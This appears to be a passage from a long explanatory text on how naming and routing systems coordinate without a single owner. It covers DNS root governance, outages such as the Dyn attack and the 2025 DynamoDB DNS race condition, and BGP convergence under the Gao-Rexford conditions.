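The ARPANET, the American research network from which the Internet grew, had a much simpler registry. The Network Information Center at the Stanford Research Institute maintained a text file, HOSTS.TXT, that listed every computer's name and address. Administrators emailed their changes to the center, which released a new version once or twice a week. All the other computers then downloaded the whole file.

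This worked for a few hundred computers. But on a network of *n* computers, the file has about *n* lines and *n* computers download it, so each release sends about *n*² lines across the network. That is 10,000 lines for 100 computers and 100 million lines for 10,000 computers. Paul Mockapetris, who designed the DNS in 1983, gave this growth as one reason to replace the file.

Delay was another problem. A university that moved a computer to a new address had to wait for the center to edit the file and then for everyone else to download it. Until then, the official file and its copies listed different addresses for the computer. Organisations with their own networks also wanted to name their machines without sending every change to California.

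### One lookup

The DNS arranges names in a hierarchy that reads from right to left. The *root* is at the top, and *top-level domains* such as .com and .uk are directly below it. Whoever controls a domain can *delegate* part of it to someone else by listing the servers that hold the records for that part. The root delegates .com to the company Verisign, Verisign delegates example.com to its owner, and the owner can create www.example.com without asking anyone.

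Suppose a browser needs the address of www.example.com. It sends the name to a *resolver*, a server that looks up names for many users and often belongs to their Internet provider. If the resolver has no stored answers, it works down the hierarchy:

1. It asks a root server, whose address came with the resolver's software. The root server replies with a list of the servers for .com.
2. It asks one of those servers, which replies with a list of the servers for example.com.
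3. It asks one of the servers for example.com, which replies with the address, such as 192.0.2.1.
4. It passes the address to the browser and stores all three answers for later.

Resolvers avoid most of this work by storing answers, which is called *caching*. When another user asks for a different .com name an hour later, the resolver already knows where the .com servers are. According to the Root Server Operators' *FAQ*, resolvers can store the root's answers for up to two days, and typically need to contact the root again for less than 1% of queries.

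Every answer has an expiry time. If the owner of example.com moves the site while a resolver's stored answer has an hour left, that resolver's users may get the old address for another hour. The DNS therefore permits conflicts between copies but limits how long they last, whereas an old copy of HOSTS.TXT could stay in use until somebody replaced it.

### One set of contents, two thousand servers

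The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit in California, is responsible for the contents of the root. Verisign turns approved changes into a new version of the root file and distributes it. Twelve organisations then use copies of that file to answer queries. Netnod's *What are root name servers?* lists them, and they include NASA, the University of Maryland, the US Army Research Lab, Japan's WIDE Project and Sweden's Netnod.

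The twelve operators share thirteen identifiers, lettered A to M, because Verisign runs two. Hundreds of machines around the world can share one identifier's address, and the network routes each query to one of them, usually nearby. The Root Server Operators counted 2,016 of these instances on 24 March 2026, up from 1,843 on their page in April 2024.

Independent operators publish many copies of a single root file, while the owners of the domains below the root make nearly all the decisions. The operators never have to negotiate over which servers are responsible for .com, because they all publish the same file. Everyone has to agree on that file, but it covers only about 1,400 top-level domains, while .com alone contains more than 150 million names.

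### The argument for a single root

Some people have always wanted more than one root. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee of engineers that oversees the development of Internet standards, set out the case against this in *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000), also known as RFC 2826. Its argument has four main steps:

1. People can communicate only if they use the same symbols and give them the same meaning. On a public network, a name must also keep its meaning when one stranger passes it to another.
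2. A full name is unique only if each part is unique within the domain above it. This applies to the root too, since two versions of .com would mean two versions of every name under it.
3. DNS software assumes that each domain has one maintainer. A resolver accepts the first matching answer it finds, and it has no means of discovering that another authority would have given a different one.
4. Two authorities could share a domain only under rules agreed in advance. For example, one might assign names with an odd number of characters and the other names with an even number. But such rules would create a single set of names again.

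The board added that it is hard in practice to move the root or to stop people from using a bad root server, because resolvers find the root through addresses stored in their own settings, which may be years out of date.

The argument is convincing that a name should lead everyone to the same place, since a link in an email is useless if it takes the sender and the recipient to different sites. It is less convincing about who should control the root. The board wrote that the root needs "a unique naming authority", but its own example has two authorities working under one set of rules. Even if the root needs one authority, the argument gives no reason to prefer ICANN over another organisation.

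Critics also disputed the technical claim. *RE: Statements against*, a 2001 post to a mailing list for network operators, called the single root a product of "a restricted implementation" and argued that separate roots could synchronise their contents. The Open Root Server Network, which closed in 2019, did this for years. It ran its own servers, mainly in Europe, to make users less dependent on the United States, and it matched ICANN's root so that names stayed unambiguous. But separate roots give the same answers only as long as their operators accept the same contents, so the network could offer very little independence from ICANN's decisions, even though it didn't rely on ICANN's servers. gem.coop has the same difficulty with Ruby packages.

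### When two systems assign the same name

Some alternative roots added their own names. One group was already offering .biz when ICANN added the same ending to its own root in 2001. A .biz address could then lead to one site through ICANN's root and to another through an alternative root. Nearly all resolvers used ICANN's root, so most people couldn't reach the sites of customers who had registered with the earlier group.

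Blockchain naming systems try to work without an organisation like ICANN. A *blockchain* is a public log that many computers maintain under fixed rules. The Ethereum Name Service uses one to record names that end in .eth, and Handshake uses another to auction top-level names. The log links each name to a cryptographic key, and only someone with the key can change the entry, so no company can reassign a name as npm reassigned kik.

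This protects an owner from a powerful registry, but if a thief copies the key and transfers the name, no official can order its return. An owner who loses the key may also lose control of the name permanently.

A blockchain also guarantees unique names only within itself. Unstoppable Domains sold names ending in .coin but stopped in 2022 because another blockchain project, Emercoin, had been issuing .coin names since 2014. The company offered its customers credit, and they kept their entries on the blockchain, but its software no longer looked those names up. The people who write browsers, wallets and resolvers had the practical power to decide which project's .coin names would work. So blockchains move the choice of a root from ICANN to software makers, who have no formal duty to agree.

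### Who can change the root

For most of ICANN's history, the US Department of Commerce had to authorise changes to the root. That role ended on 1 October 2016, when the department let its contract with ICANN expire. Oversight passed to ICANN's own structures, which bring together governments, companies, engineers and Internet users. Four American states had sued to prevent the transfer, but a federal judge in Texas refused to intervene.

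Users noticed no difference, because ICANN continued to do the same work. But the American government had lost its formal veto over a list the whole world used. It kept some indirect influence, since ICANN is a Californian corporation and has to obey American courts and sanctions.

A much harder test came on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine's government asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains, including .ru, to help cancel the security certificates of sites that used them, and to shut down root servers in Russia. Göran Marby, then ICANN's chief executive, refused on 2 March and gave several reasons:

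- ICANN's mission was to keep the Internet working, and this did not include punishing countries or cutting off their access.
- For national domains, ICANN mostly checked and carried out requests from the authorised managers in each country. No agreed policy let it disconnect a domain on its own initiative.
- ICANN had no power to cancel the certificates, and the root servers belonged to independent operators.
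- Taking sides would undermine trust in the global system, and people needed Internet access to get reliable information about the war.

ICANN's position meant that Ukraine could not use the DNS against the country that was invading it. Ukraine's request was understandable, but granting it would have shown every government that ICANN could remove a country from the DNS under enough pressure. Removal might not have worked for long inside Russia, where the law already provided for a national copy of the DNS that Russian resolvers could have used to keep finding .ru sites. People elsewhere would have lost access to those sites, and the world would have had two roots.

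The root server operators' independence is a further check on ICANN. The operators' *FAQ* commits them to serve every country and top-level domain equally, and warns that requests to block any of them may be "politely declined or ignored". But nobody outside the group has had much power over the operators. Many of them have done the job since the early days of the DNS, and there has never been a settled procedure for replacing one that performs badly.

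RIPE NCC's *ICANN consultation functional model for root server system governance* (2025) describes a working group's draft, which proposed a council with twelve votes for the root server operators and twelve for the organisations that run top-level domains. The council would set up a function for appointing and removing operators. ICANN's security advisers supported the model and praised the operators' independence and "exemplary uptime record" (SSAC, 2025).

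Verd (2026) wrote on the working group's behalf that it had approved its final report on 18 February 2026 and sent it to ICANN's board. ICANN's March presentation, *The Root Server System Governance Structure* (2026), still described a proposed process for putting the reform into effect. The reform would correct a weakness, but a council that can remove a negligent operator could also threaten one that resists political pressure. Giving the operators half the votes reduces that danger but also makes it harder to remove a negligent operator.

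### Turning quarrels into procedure

Most disputes are about ordinary names such as those under .com. These names usually go to whoever registers them first, which in the 1990s encouraged people to register famous brands and offer to sell them to the companies concerned. ICANN adopted the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy in 1999 to deal with this. Anyone who registers a .com name agrees to it. To win a name, a complainant has to prove three things:

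1. The name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights.
2. The current holder has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
3. The holder registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

One or three outside panellists read written arguments from both sides. They can cancel the name or transfer it, but they can't award money. A holder who loses has ten business days to start a court case, which puts the transfer on hold. Koçulu had none of these protections when npm gave kik to another owner.

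The policy doesn't always favour famous people. In 2000 a panel refused to give the musician Sting the name sting.com, partly because "sting" is an ordinary English word. The address now leads to his official site, so he and the holder presumably negotiated the transfer that the central authority had declined to order.

The number of disputes has hardly fallen. The World Intellectual Property Organization, the largest provider of panels, received more than 6,000 complaints in 2024. The policy also provides no way to choose between two honest claimants. An airline and a maker of taps are both called Delta, and each has a good claim to the word, but only the airline has delta.com. This is a resource conflict, and the DNS reduces it only by offering other names, such as deltafaucet.com.

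Disputes over top-level domains can take even longer. The company Amazon applied for .amazon in 2012. Brazil and Peru objected because the name also belonged to a region and its people, and ICANN rejected the application in 2014. An independent panel found in 2017 that ICANN had not justified the rejection. Further talks failed, and ICANN let the application proceed in 2019. By then, everyone knew which record was in dispute and who would decide, but they still disagreed about what it should contain.

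### Why attacks on the root have done little damage

An attack that stopped every root server for long enough would stop almost every lookup on the Internet. Attackers tried on 23 December 2025, flooding ten of the thirteen root identifiers with traffic that peaked at over one terabit per second. The Root Server Operators' *December 2025 DDoS against multiple DNS root servers* (2026) reports that some servers failed to answer some queries, but that the operators knew of no errors visible to users. The attack lasted just under ten minutes and ended before the operators acted against it.

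Resolvers rarely needed the root during those ten minutes, because they had stored its earlier answers. Those that did need it could try another root server if the first didn't reply. Caching would give much less protection against an attack that lasted longer than two days. Spare capacity helps with slower problems, such as the traffic increase in mid-2026, when a group of networks doubled the root's normal load from 1.6 million to 3.2 million queries per second for about a week, according to the Root Server Operators' *June 2026 Traffic Increase* (2026).

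The operators also avoid all depending on the same software and hardware. The Root Server Operators' *Root Server System 2026 Technical Diversity Report* (2026) lists four different name server programs, three families of operating system and several makers of hardware. Many root servers should therefore keep working if one program has a bug.

Keeping many copies of the root creates some conflicts between them. In May 2024 one of the thirteen root servers, run by the American network company Cogent, stopped keeping up with changes to the root. CircleID's *Unexplained glitch disrupts root server raises security concerns* (2024) reports that engineers postponed new security keys for .gov and .int, because lookups could have become less secure if the root servers had published different keys. The fault delayed these changes for everyone, even though the other servers were working.

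Extra copies also don't protect against a mistake in the original. In October 2009 a faulty update at Sweden's registry left a dot out of the records for .se, and the servers for .se copied the error. Every .se domain became unreachable for many users until the registry corrected the file and stored answers expired. The root's managers change its contents slowly and cautiously partly because a similar mistake there would affect far more people.

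An impostor can also pose as a root server. On 20 June 2025 a network in Kazakhstan announced false routes for eight of the root identifiers, and some queries from the region went to unauthorised servers for about 90 minutes. The Root Server Operators' *June 2025 Route Hijack of Root Server Address Prefixes* (2025) says the companies involved had not explained why. The operators advised resolvers to check the digital signatures on DNS answers. This check can't stop a query from going to the wrong server, but it exposes a forged reply.

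### Changing a key that everyone stores

The signatures form a chain in which the root's signature authenticates the key of .com, and .com's signature authenticates the key of example.com. No zone above the root can authenticate the root's key, so every resolver that checks signatures must store a copy in advance. If ICANN changed the root's key, a resolver that still had only the old one would reject genuine answers, and its users would lose access to most sites.

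The root has had signatures since 2010. ICANN planned the first change of key for 2017 but postponed it to 2018, as Wessels and Arends, in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, recount. The second change has followed a schedule in IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, published by the department of ICANN that manages the root:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2025 | The new key appears in the root beside the old one |
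| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically should begin to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key takes over the signing |
| 11 January 2027 | ICANN is due to revoke the old key |
| 22 March 2027 | ICANN is due to remove it |

The long overlap resembles Wikidata's move, when the old and new language links worked side by side. Automatic updating also relies on the old key, which signs the new one. A resolver adds the new key to its settings after seeing it with a valid signature for 30 days.

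By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had the new one, according to ICANN. Those that don't report may well be older and less carefully maintained. The switch took place on schedule. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, says that ICANN announced four days later that the switch was complete and that it was assessing reports of problems on some systems. Even a change that nobody disputes takes more than two years, because ICANN controls the root's key but can't install it on other people's machines.

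### The attack on Dyn

The DNS has proved more fragile below the root. On 21 October 2016, attackers used a network of hijacked cameras, video recorders and other household devices to flood Dyn, a company that ran name servers for other businesses, with traffic. For much of the day, many people in the United States and Europe couldn't reach Twitter, Netflix, Spotify or Reddit.

The root, the .com servers and the websites' own computers were all working. The .com servers could still refer a resolver to Dyn for the address of twitter.com, but Dyn's servers often didn't reply. Caching gave less protection than it does for the root, because busy sites often set expiry times of a few minutes so they can redirect visitors quickly. As stored answers expired, resolvers queried Dyn repeatedly, which added to the flood.

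Each of these companies had made a sensible choice, because Dyn had specialist staff and servers around the world and was probably more reliable than anything most customers could have run themselves. But so many of them chose Dyn that a system designed to divide control acquired a single point of failure that nobody had planned. Delegation lets every owner choose a provider separately, but the DNS does not stop them all from choosing the same one. Large providers are still attractive for the reasons Dyn was, and a fault in the DNS records of one Amazon service started the outage of October 2025.

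A company can list name servers from two providers so that resolvers can use the second if the first fails. It then has to pay both and keep their records identical. If an update reaches only one provider, the two copies conflict, and visitors may get different addresses depending on which provider answers.

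## The Amazon outage of October 2025: automated writers and one shared record

Nine years, almost to the day, after an outside attack brought down Dyn, Amazon's own software emptied a DNS record that thousands of websites and apps depended on. The record held the address of DynamoDB, a database service, in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, rents DynamoDB to customers and also uses it to run many of its own services. Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that, among other effects, the messaging app Signal stopped working, British taxpayers couldn't reach the tax authority's portal, and one brand of Internet-connected mattress became practically useless.

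The programs involved all belonged to Amazon, worked on the same record and served the same purpose. They still undid one another's work because the write rule allowed an out-of-date change.

### The Planner and the Enactors

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program that manage DynamoDB's DNS records. The Planner monitors the load balancers, which spread requests over DynamoDB's servers, and regularly produces a new plan for how much traffic each should get. The Enactors apply the plan by changing the records in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. One Enactor runs in each of three *availability zones*, groups of data centres that Amazon designs to fail separately. Each Enactor tries to apply the latest plan to all of DynamoDB's names, or *endpoints*, so one working Enactor is enough to keep the records up to date.

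Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, gave more detail in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each plan has its own complete set of DNS records, and the name customers use points to one of these sets. To switch plans, an Enactor builds the new set and then moves the pointer. It also deletes the sets of very old plans, because Amazon worried about running out of room for records.

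### How the address disappeared

Howard made up the plan numbers 110 and 145 for illustration. With the two Enactors labelled A and B, the failure went like this:

1. A picks up plan 110. It checks once that 110 is newer than the plan in use, and starts working through the endpoints.
2. At several endpoints A finds that another Enactor has the lock, so it waits and tries again. It loses several times in a row, which is very unusual, and falls far behind.
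3. The Planner continues to produce plans and reaches 145.
4. B picks up plan 145 and quickly applies it to every endpoint.
5. B starts its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 145.
6. A finally gets the lock for the main endpoint and points it to plan 110. A's check from step 1 is out of date by now, but A doesn't repeat it.
7. B's clean-up deletes plan 110. The main endpoint now points to nothing, and anyone who looks it up gets an answer with no addresses in it.
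8. The Enactors try to install newer plans and fail. Every update must also save the plan it replaces in a *rollback record*, so that operators can return to it. That plan no longer exists, so the save fails, and the rest of the update fails with it.

Without step 8, the next plan would have repaired the record, and Howard believed the service would have recovered very quickly. Instead, engineers had to restore it by hand.

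Two programmers reproduced the race from Amazon's summary, using software that tries every possible order of events. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, needed only two Enactors and a few plans. The faster Enactor applied plan 4, the slower one then applied plan 3, and the faster one deleted plan 3. Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, found that the error couldn't occur if an Enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in one uninterrupted step, but appeared once the model split these into separate steps. Both models simplify Amazon's system, but they confirm that the sequence in the summary is enough to cause the failure.

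### Why the lock did not help

Amazon's Enactors used a lock. Other AWS teams with a similar arrangement store their locks in DynamoDB, but the DynamoDB team needed one that would work while DynamoDB was down. It therefore put the lock in Route 53, as a text record containing the name of the machine holding the lock and an expiry time.

The lock works because of two rules in *ChangeResourceRecordSets*, AWS's instructions for changing Route 53. The service makes either all the changes in a batch or none, and a request to delete a record must state the record's exact values. An Enactor begins each batch by deleting the lock record, using the values it last read, and creating it again. If another Enactor has taken the lock since then, the deletion fails and so does the whole batch.

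Howard said the lock was not the problem, and the sequence of events supports this. A held the lock when it installed plan 110. The lock stopped two Enactors from changing an endpoint at the same time, but the Enactor holding it could install any plan, however old.

Locks have a related weakness. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, describes a program that obtains a lock and then pauses until the lock expires. Another program takes the lock and writes, and then the first one resumes and overwrites the result. The usual remedy is a *fencing token*, a number that increases each time a program acquires the lock. In an example from Hazelcast, a maker of data-storage software, the first program gets token 1 and pauses, a second program takes the lock, and the storage service then refuses the first program's write.

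A fencing token would not have prevented the DynamoDB outage, because A's long delay came before it got the lock. A would have had the newest token and the oldest plan, so the system needed to check the plan's number rather than the token's.

### The missing rule

The write rule should have compared plan numbers at the moment of writing and rejected any plan older than the one in use. It would then have stopped A from replacing plan 145 with plan 110, and B could have deleted plan 110 safely because nothing would have pointed to it.

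This is the validation step of optimistic concurrency control, and Amazon already offered it to customers. AWS publishes sample code for DynamoDB that accepts a write only if its timestamp is at least as late as the stored one. The Enactors could have got the same protection in Route 53 with the technique they used for the lock:

1. A reads a text record that contains the number of the plan in use, 109, and checks that its own plan is newer.
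2. A sends a batch that deletes the record with the value 109, creates it again with the value 110, and moves the pointer to plan 110.
3. If B has changed the number to 145 in the meantime, the deletion fails and the pointer stays where it is.
4. A reads the number again, finds 145, and drops its plan.

Operators sometimes want to return to an older plan, which this rule would prevent. They could get around it by reissuing the old plan under a new number.

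The clean-up program needed its own rule never to delete the active plan, an invariant that Younas and Demirbas both tested. If it had enforced this rule, customers would have used the outdated plan 110 until the next update, which would have been far better than having no address. Clean-up programs are dangerous in general because their job is to delete things. In February 2026, one at the network company Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that it withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' Internet addresses and caused a six-hour outage.

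The Enactors had a copy conflict by the tests used for the office calendar. Nothing was scarce, and both were meant to put the newest plan in place, so A would have dropped plan 110 if its information had included plan 145. There was only one official record, but A was using an old reading of it, like the agent that overwrote the bank balance.

Messages between the Enactors would not have reliably replaced the missing rule. B could have sent A a message about plan 145, but A might still have written before it arrived. Amazon had also kept the Enactors from communicating, because every connection is another thing that can fail.

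### From one record to a fifteen-hour outage

Amazon's engineers restored the address in less than three hours, but the other services took much longer to recover. All times are Pacific.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm, 19 October | DynamoDB's main endpoint loses its addresses |
| 12:38 am, 20 October | Engineers identify the DNS records as the source |
| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring the records |
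| 2:40 am | The last stored copies of the empty answer expire |
| 5:28 am | EC2, which rents out virtual machines, can start new ones again |
| 10:36 am | New machines get their network settings at normal speed |
| 1:50 pm | EC2 is fully back to normal |
| 2:20 pm | AWS considers the event over |

The first delay was partly due to the number of alarms. Hundreds went off in Howard's team alone, and the engineers took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. Many of their repair tools also relied on the Enactors working.

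EC2 runs virtual machines on physical servers, and a manager program has to renew a lease with each server every few minutes. Renewal requires DynamoDB, so leases expired throughout the outage. Virtual machines that were already running were unaffected, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, so many servers needed a lease that requests timed out before the managers got to them, and the retries made the queue longer. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They eventually limited new requests and restarted some of the managers to clear the queues.

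A backlog of network settings for new machines then formed too, and it disrupted the load balancers. A health-checking system tested new machines before their settings had arrived, so working equipment failed one test and passed the next. The system repeatedly removed this equipment from DNS and put it back. At 9:36 am engineers switched off the automatic removal.

### Three Enactors instead of one

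Amazon ran three Enactors to avoid a single point of failure. This redundancy made the outage possible because it allowed two Enactors to race. The Surfing Complexity post *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) names five mechanisms that contributed, all of which Amazon had added for reliability: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record.

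A single Enactor might seem safer, especially since DynamoDB ran without any for several days. By 5:38 am on 20 October, Amazon had switched off the automation in every region because the same race could have happened anywhere, and it began restoring the automation on 24 October. Amazon adds capacity weeks or months before it needs it, so the service coped, and stopping the automation did much less harm than one bad write had.

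But Amazon was also lucky that nothing else went wrong during those days. When an availability zone partly fails, the Enactors have to move traffic elsewhere quickly, and a single Enactor might be in that zone. Three Enactors with a proper version check would be safer than either one Enactor or three without the check.

Such a mistake is hard to find by testing. Howard pointed out that a test could run a million times without producing the fatal order of events. On AWS, however, errors with a one-in-a-million chance happened a few times a second in 2015 and now happen thousands of times a second, according to Brooker (2026) in *Project C2*. Brooker also reports that subtle bugs tend to collect in code that handles failures. Programs rarely run that code, and extra protection adds more of it.

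Amazon fixed the race by 22 October and installed the fix everywhere by 28 October. To check the fix, the team built its first formal model of this part of DynamoDB. The model showed that the original design was correct and that later changes had introduced the race, so a model made at the start would have caught it only if someone had kept the model up to date. The team also used Amazon's AI assistant, Amazon Q, to help compare the model with the code running on the night of the outage. AWS promised changes elsewhere too, including a test of EC2's recovery from lost leases and a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

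### The arithmetic of dependence

*Availability* is the share of time that a service works. A service with 99.99% availability can be down for about 53 minutes a year. DynamoDB's outage lasted 172 minutes, from when the address was lost to when the last empty answers expired. That is more than three years of downtime at the 99.99% level.

Suppose a program can't work without certain other services, and all of them fail independently. AWS's *Availability* explains that the program's overall availability is then the product of the separate figures:

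*A* = *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ

A program that is available 99.99% of the time on its own, but needs two services with the same availability, is up 0.9999³ of the time, or about 99.97%. Its expected downtime rises from 53 minutes a year to 158. If it needed nine such services, it would be down for about 8 hours and 45 minutes a year.

Backups have the opposite effect. If either of two services will do, and each is down 0.1% of the time, both are down at once only one millionth of the time (0.001 × 0.001). This amounts to 32 seconds a year, compared with nearly nine hours for one service.

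This calculation is wrong if the two services share a dependency. Suppose both need the same database, which has an availability of 99.99%. Both services are down whenever the database is down, which is about 53 minutes a year. The program's expected downtime is then about a hundred times the figure for independent backups, even though the database is more reliable than either service.

Engineers at Google make the same point in *The Calculus of Service Availability*. In theory, three independent copies that are each available 99.9% of the time give 99.9999999% availability, but the article warns that real failures are never completely independent. It adds that distance doesn't always indicate independence. During the outage, for example, some customers of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, couldn't run queries in any region for about an hour and a half, because a defect made every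 region consult a login service in Northern Virginia.

A single physical event can also destroy several backups. In March 2026, drone strikes hit AWS data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain affected several zones and was more than Amazon's multi-zone services could withstand.

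The formula for services in series also assumes that a program recovers as soon as the services it needs do. EC2 took more than eleven hours to return to normal after engineers restored DynamoDB's records. Its servers had all lost their leases in the same period and then competed for new ones. Simultaneous failures can therefore increase total downtime as well as concentrate it.

### One large failure or many small ones

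In *Service Reliability Mathematics*, Osmani (2025) compares one eight-hour outage with 480 one-minute outages. The total downtime is the same, but the consequences for a business are very different. A similar comparison applies to 100 services that are each down for eight hours a year, either at independent times or all together because they rely on one record.

| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
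|---|---|---|
| Downtime of each service | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Average number down at any moment | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Time when all 100 are down | Practically none | 8 hours |
| Time when at least one is down | About 765 hours | 8 hours |

The third row matters to people who can switch services, such as users of a messaging app that fails, who can try another app unless it has failed too. The last row matters to a program that needs all 100 services. It would be down for about 765 hours a year if the services failed independently, but for only eight if they failed together. A company whose program needs several Amazon services can therefore have a good reason to use them all in one region, even though this makes the country more vulnerable to a failure there.

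A central service's record can also be more uneven than its average suggests. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes a consultant, Roman Siewko, who put availability at 99.84% over the year to 25 October 2025 and 99.95% over five years. That comes to about 14 hours of downtime in one year and 22 in five, so most of the five-year total came from this one outage. A customer who judged Amazon by the four years before the outage would have seen an excellent service and had little warning of how many other customers would fail at the same time.

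Amazon's long-term plan is to divide DynamoDB into *cells*, smaller copies of the service that each serve some of the customers. Each cell will have its own DNS name and its own system for managing that name, so a mistake like the one in October should affect only one cell. Customers have to update their software for this to work fully. If there were ten equal cells, and each failed as often as the undivided service did, the average customer would have the same downtime as before, but a single failure would affect only a tenth of customers. Howard warned that more complex systems tend to fail more often. If the extra complexity made each cell fail 20% more often, the average customer would have 20% more downtime, but all customers would be much less likely to lose the service at once.

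## Internet routing and bargaining: agreement without a central record

Amazon could fix its faulty write rule within days because it owned every program involved. The programs that direct Internet traffic have many owners, because the Internet consists of separately run networks belonging to Internet providers, universities, cloud companies and others. A report on the routing mailing list of RIPE, a forum for network operators, counted 79,972 networks on 5 December 2026. Each network chooses its own paths from those its neighbours offer. Unlike the DNS, which has a single root, routing has no official table of correct paths.

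### How a path spreads

Networks make these offers through the *Border Gateway Protocol* (BGP). Suppose a university holds the 256 addresses that begin with 192.0.2 and buys Internet access from a regional provider, which buys access from a national carrier.

1. The university announces to the regional provider that it can deliver traffic for those addresses.
2. The provider adds its own number to the announcement and passes it to the carrier, which now knows a path through the provider to the university.
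3. The carrier may hear of other paths from other neighbours. It picks one and ignores the rest.
4. The carrier adds its own number and announces the chosen path to whichever neighbours it likes. By announcing a path, it offers to carry their traffic.
5. If a link on the path fails, the networks that used it withdraw their announcements, and their neighbours choose again.

Traffic to the university travels in the opposite direction to the announcements. To prevent loops, a network rejects any path that already contains its own number.

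According to Gao and Rexford's *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* (2001), a network choosing among paths first compares the preference scores it has assigned them, and uses path length only to break ties. It can therefore choose a long, cheap path over a short, expensive one, and its operator doesn't have to tell anyone why.

BGP is a limited form of negotiation, because networks can offer and withdraw paths but can't explain their preferences or propose a trade. People do most of the bargaining beforehand, when they agree on contracts that determine which networks connect and who pays.

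### Three networks that never settle

Local choices can conflict so badly that they never settle. Griffin and Wilfong, in *An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties*, give an example called Bad Gadget. Networks 1, 2 and 3 all want to reach network 0, and each has a direct link to it. But each would rather go through one particular neighbour, as long as that neighbour is using its own direct link:

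- Network 1 prefers the path 1-3-0 to 1-0.
- Network 2 prefers 2-1-0 to 2-0.
- Network 3 prefers 3-2-0 to 3-0.

*Stable Policy Routing with Provider Independence* (Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan, 2005) traces what happens if network 2 starts with its favourite path and the others use their direct links.

| Step | What happens | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 1-0 | 2-1-0 | 3-0 |
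| 1 | Network 1 sees that 3 is using its direct link, and switches | 1-3-0 | 2-1-0 (broken) | 3-0 |
| 2 | Network 2 has lost its path through 1, and falls back | 1-3-0 | 2-0 | 3-0 |
| 3 | Network 3 sees that 2 is using its direct link, and switches | 1-3-0 (broken) | 2-0 | 3-2-0 |
| 4 | Network 1 has lost its path through 3, and falls back | 1-0 | 2-0 | 3-2-0 |
| 5 | Network 2 sees that 1 is using its direct link, and switches | 1-0 | 2-1-0 | 3-2-0 (broken) |
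| 6 | Network 3 has lost its path through 2, and falls back | 1-0 | 2-1-0 | 3-0 |

Step 6 is the same as the start, so the cycle repeats forever. A different starting point or order of moves wouldn't help, because the routes are stable only if each network uses its direct path exactly when its preferred neighbour doesn't. Direct and indirect paths would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three networks.

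When two networks each prefer to route through the other, there are two stable outcomes. In each, one network gets its preferred path and the other uses its direct path. The networks can oscillate if they always switch at the same time, but they settle as soon as one switches alone. Timing determines which network gets its preferred path, as it determined the outcome in the office calendar example.

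The networks in Bad Gadget have conflicting aims. Each has information about which paths its neighbours are using, and the links have ample capacity, but network 1 prefers that network 3 route directly, while network 3 prefers to route through network 2. A central table of paths wouldn't end the conflict because no set of entries satisfies all three networks, so someone would have to override at least one network's preference.

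A central registry could instead collect every network's preferences and look for such conflicts in advance. Gao and Rexford give three reasons why this is unlikely to work:

- Many providers don't want to reveal their policies and may not keep their entries up to date.
- Checking the policies is an *NP-complete* problem, which means that no known method is fast in every large case.
- A set of policies that passes the check may stop working when a link fails. Griffin and Wilfong describe a stable system that turns into Bad Gadget after losing one link.

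### Rules that let local choices settle

Gao and Rexford proved that networks can avoid these cycles without revealing their preferences if they all follow a few rules. The rules rely on two common kinds of contract. A *customer* pays a *provider* to connect it to the rest of the Internet. Two *peers* exchange traffic between their own customers, usually for free. The paths will settle under these conditions:

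1. Every network prefers paths through its customers to paths through its peers or providers.
2. A network announces paths it learned from a peer or provider only to its customers. It can announce its own addresses and its customers' paths to everyone.
3. No network is indirectly its own provider. If A buys from B and B buys from C, then C can't buy from A.

The proof works through the networks in two passes. The first starts at the destination and moves up from customers to providers. A network that has a path through a customer will choose such a path, and its customers have already settled, so it can settle too. The second pass moves down from providers to customers, and the remaining networks choose among paths from peers and providers that have settled. A peer that hasn't settled yet doesn't matter, because condition 2 forbids it from announcing the kind of path it will end up with.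 The result holds for any starting point and any order of updates, provided that every network keeps getting its turn, and it still holds after links fail.

Bad Gadget breaks these conditions. Suppose network 0 is a customer of the other three. Network 1 can prefer the path through network 3 only if network 3 is also its customer. By the same reasoning, network 2 must be a customer of network 3, and network 1 a customer of network 2. Network 1 would then indirectly be its own provider, which condition 3 rules out.

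Networks have good commercial reasons to meet the conditions. A provider doesn't have to pay a customer to deliver traffic, but it may have to pay its own provider. A small network that announced one provider's paths to another would carry traffic between them and have to pay both. Circular contracts are unlikely because networks usually buy access from larger ones, so a national carrier has little reason to become the customer of a city network. Gao and Rexford suggested that these practices might explain why nobody had yet seen policies cause endless oscillation on the Internet. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong were more cautious in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (2002), writing that nobody knew whether policy conflicts had caused any of the instability researchers had observed.

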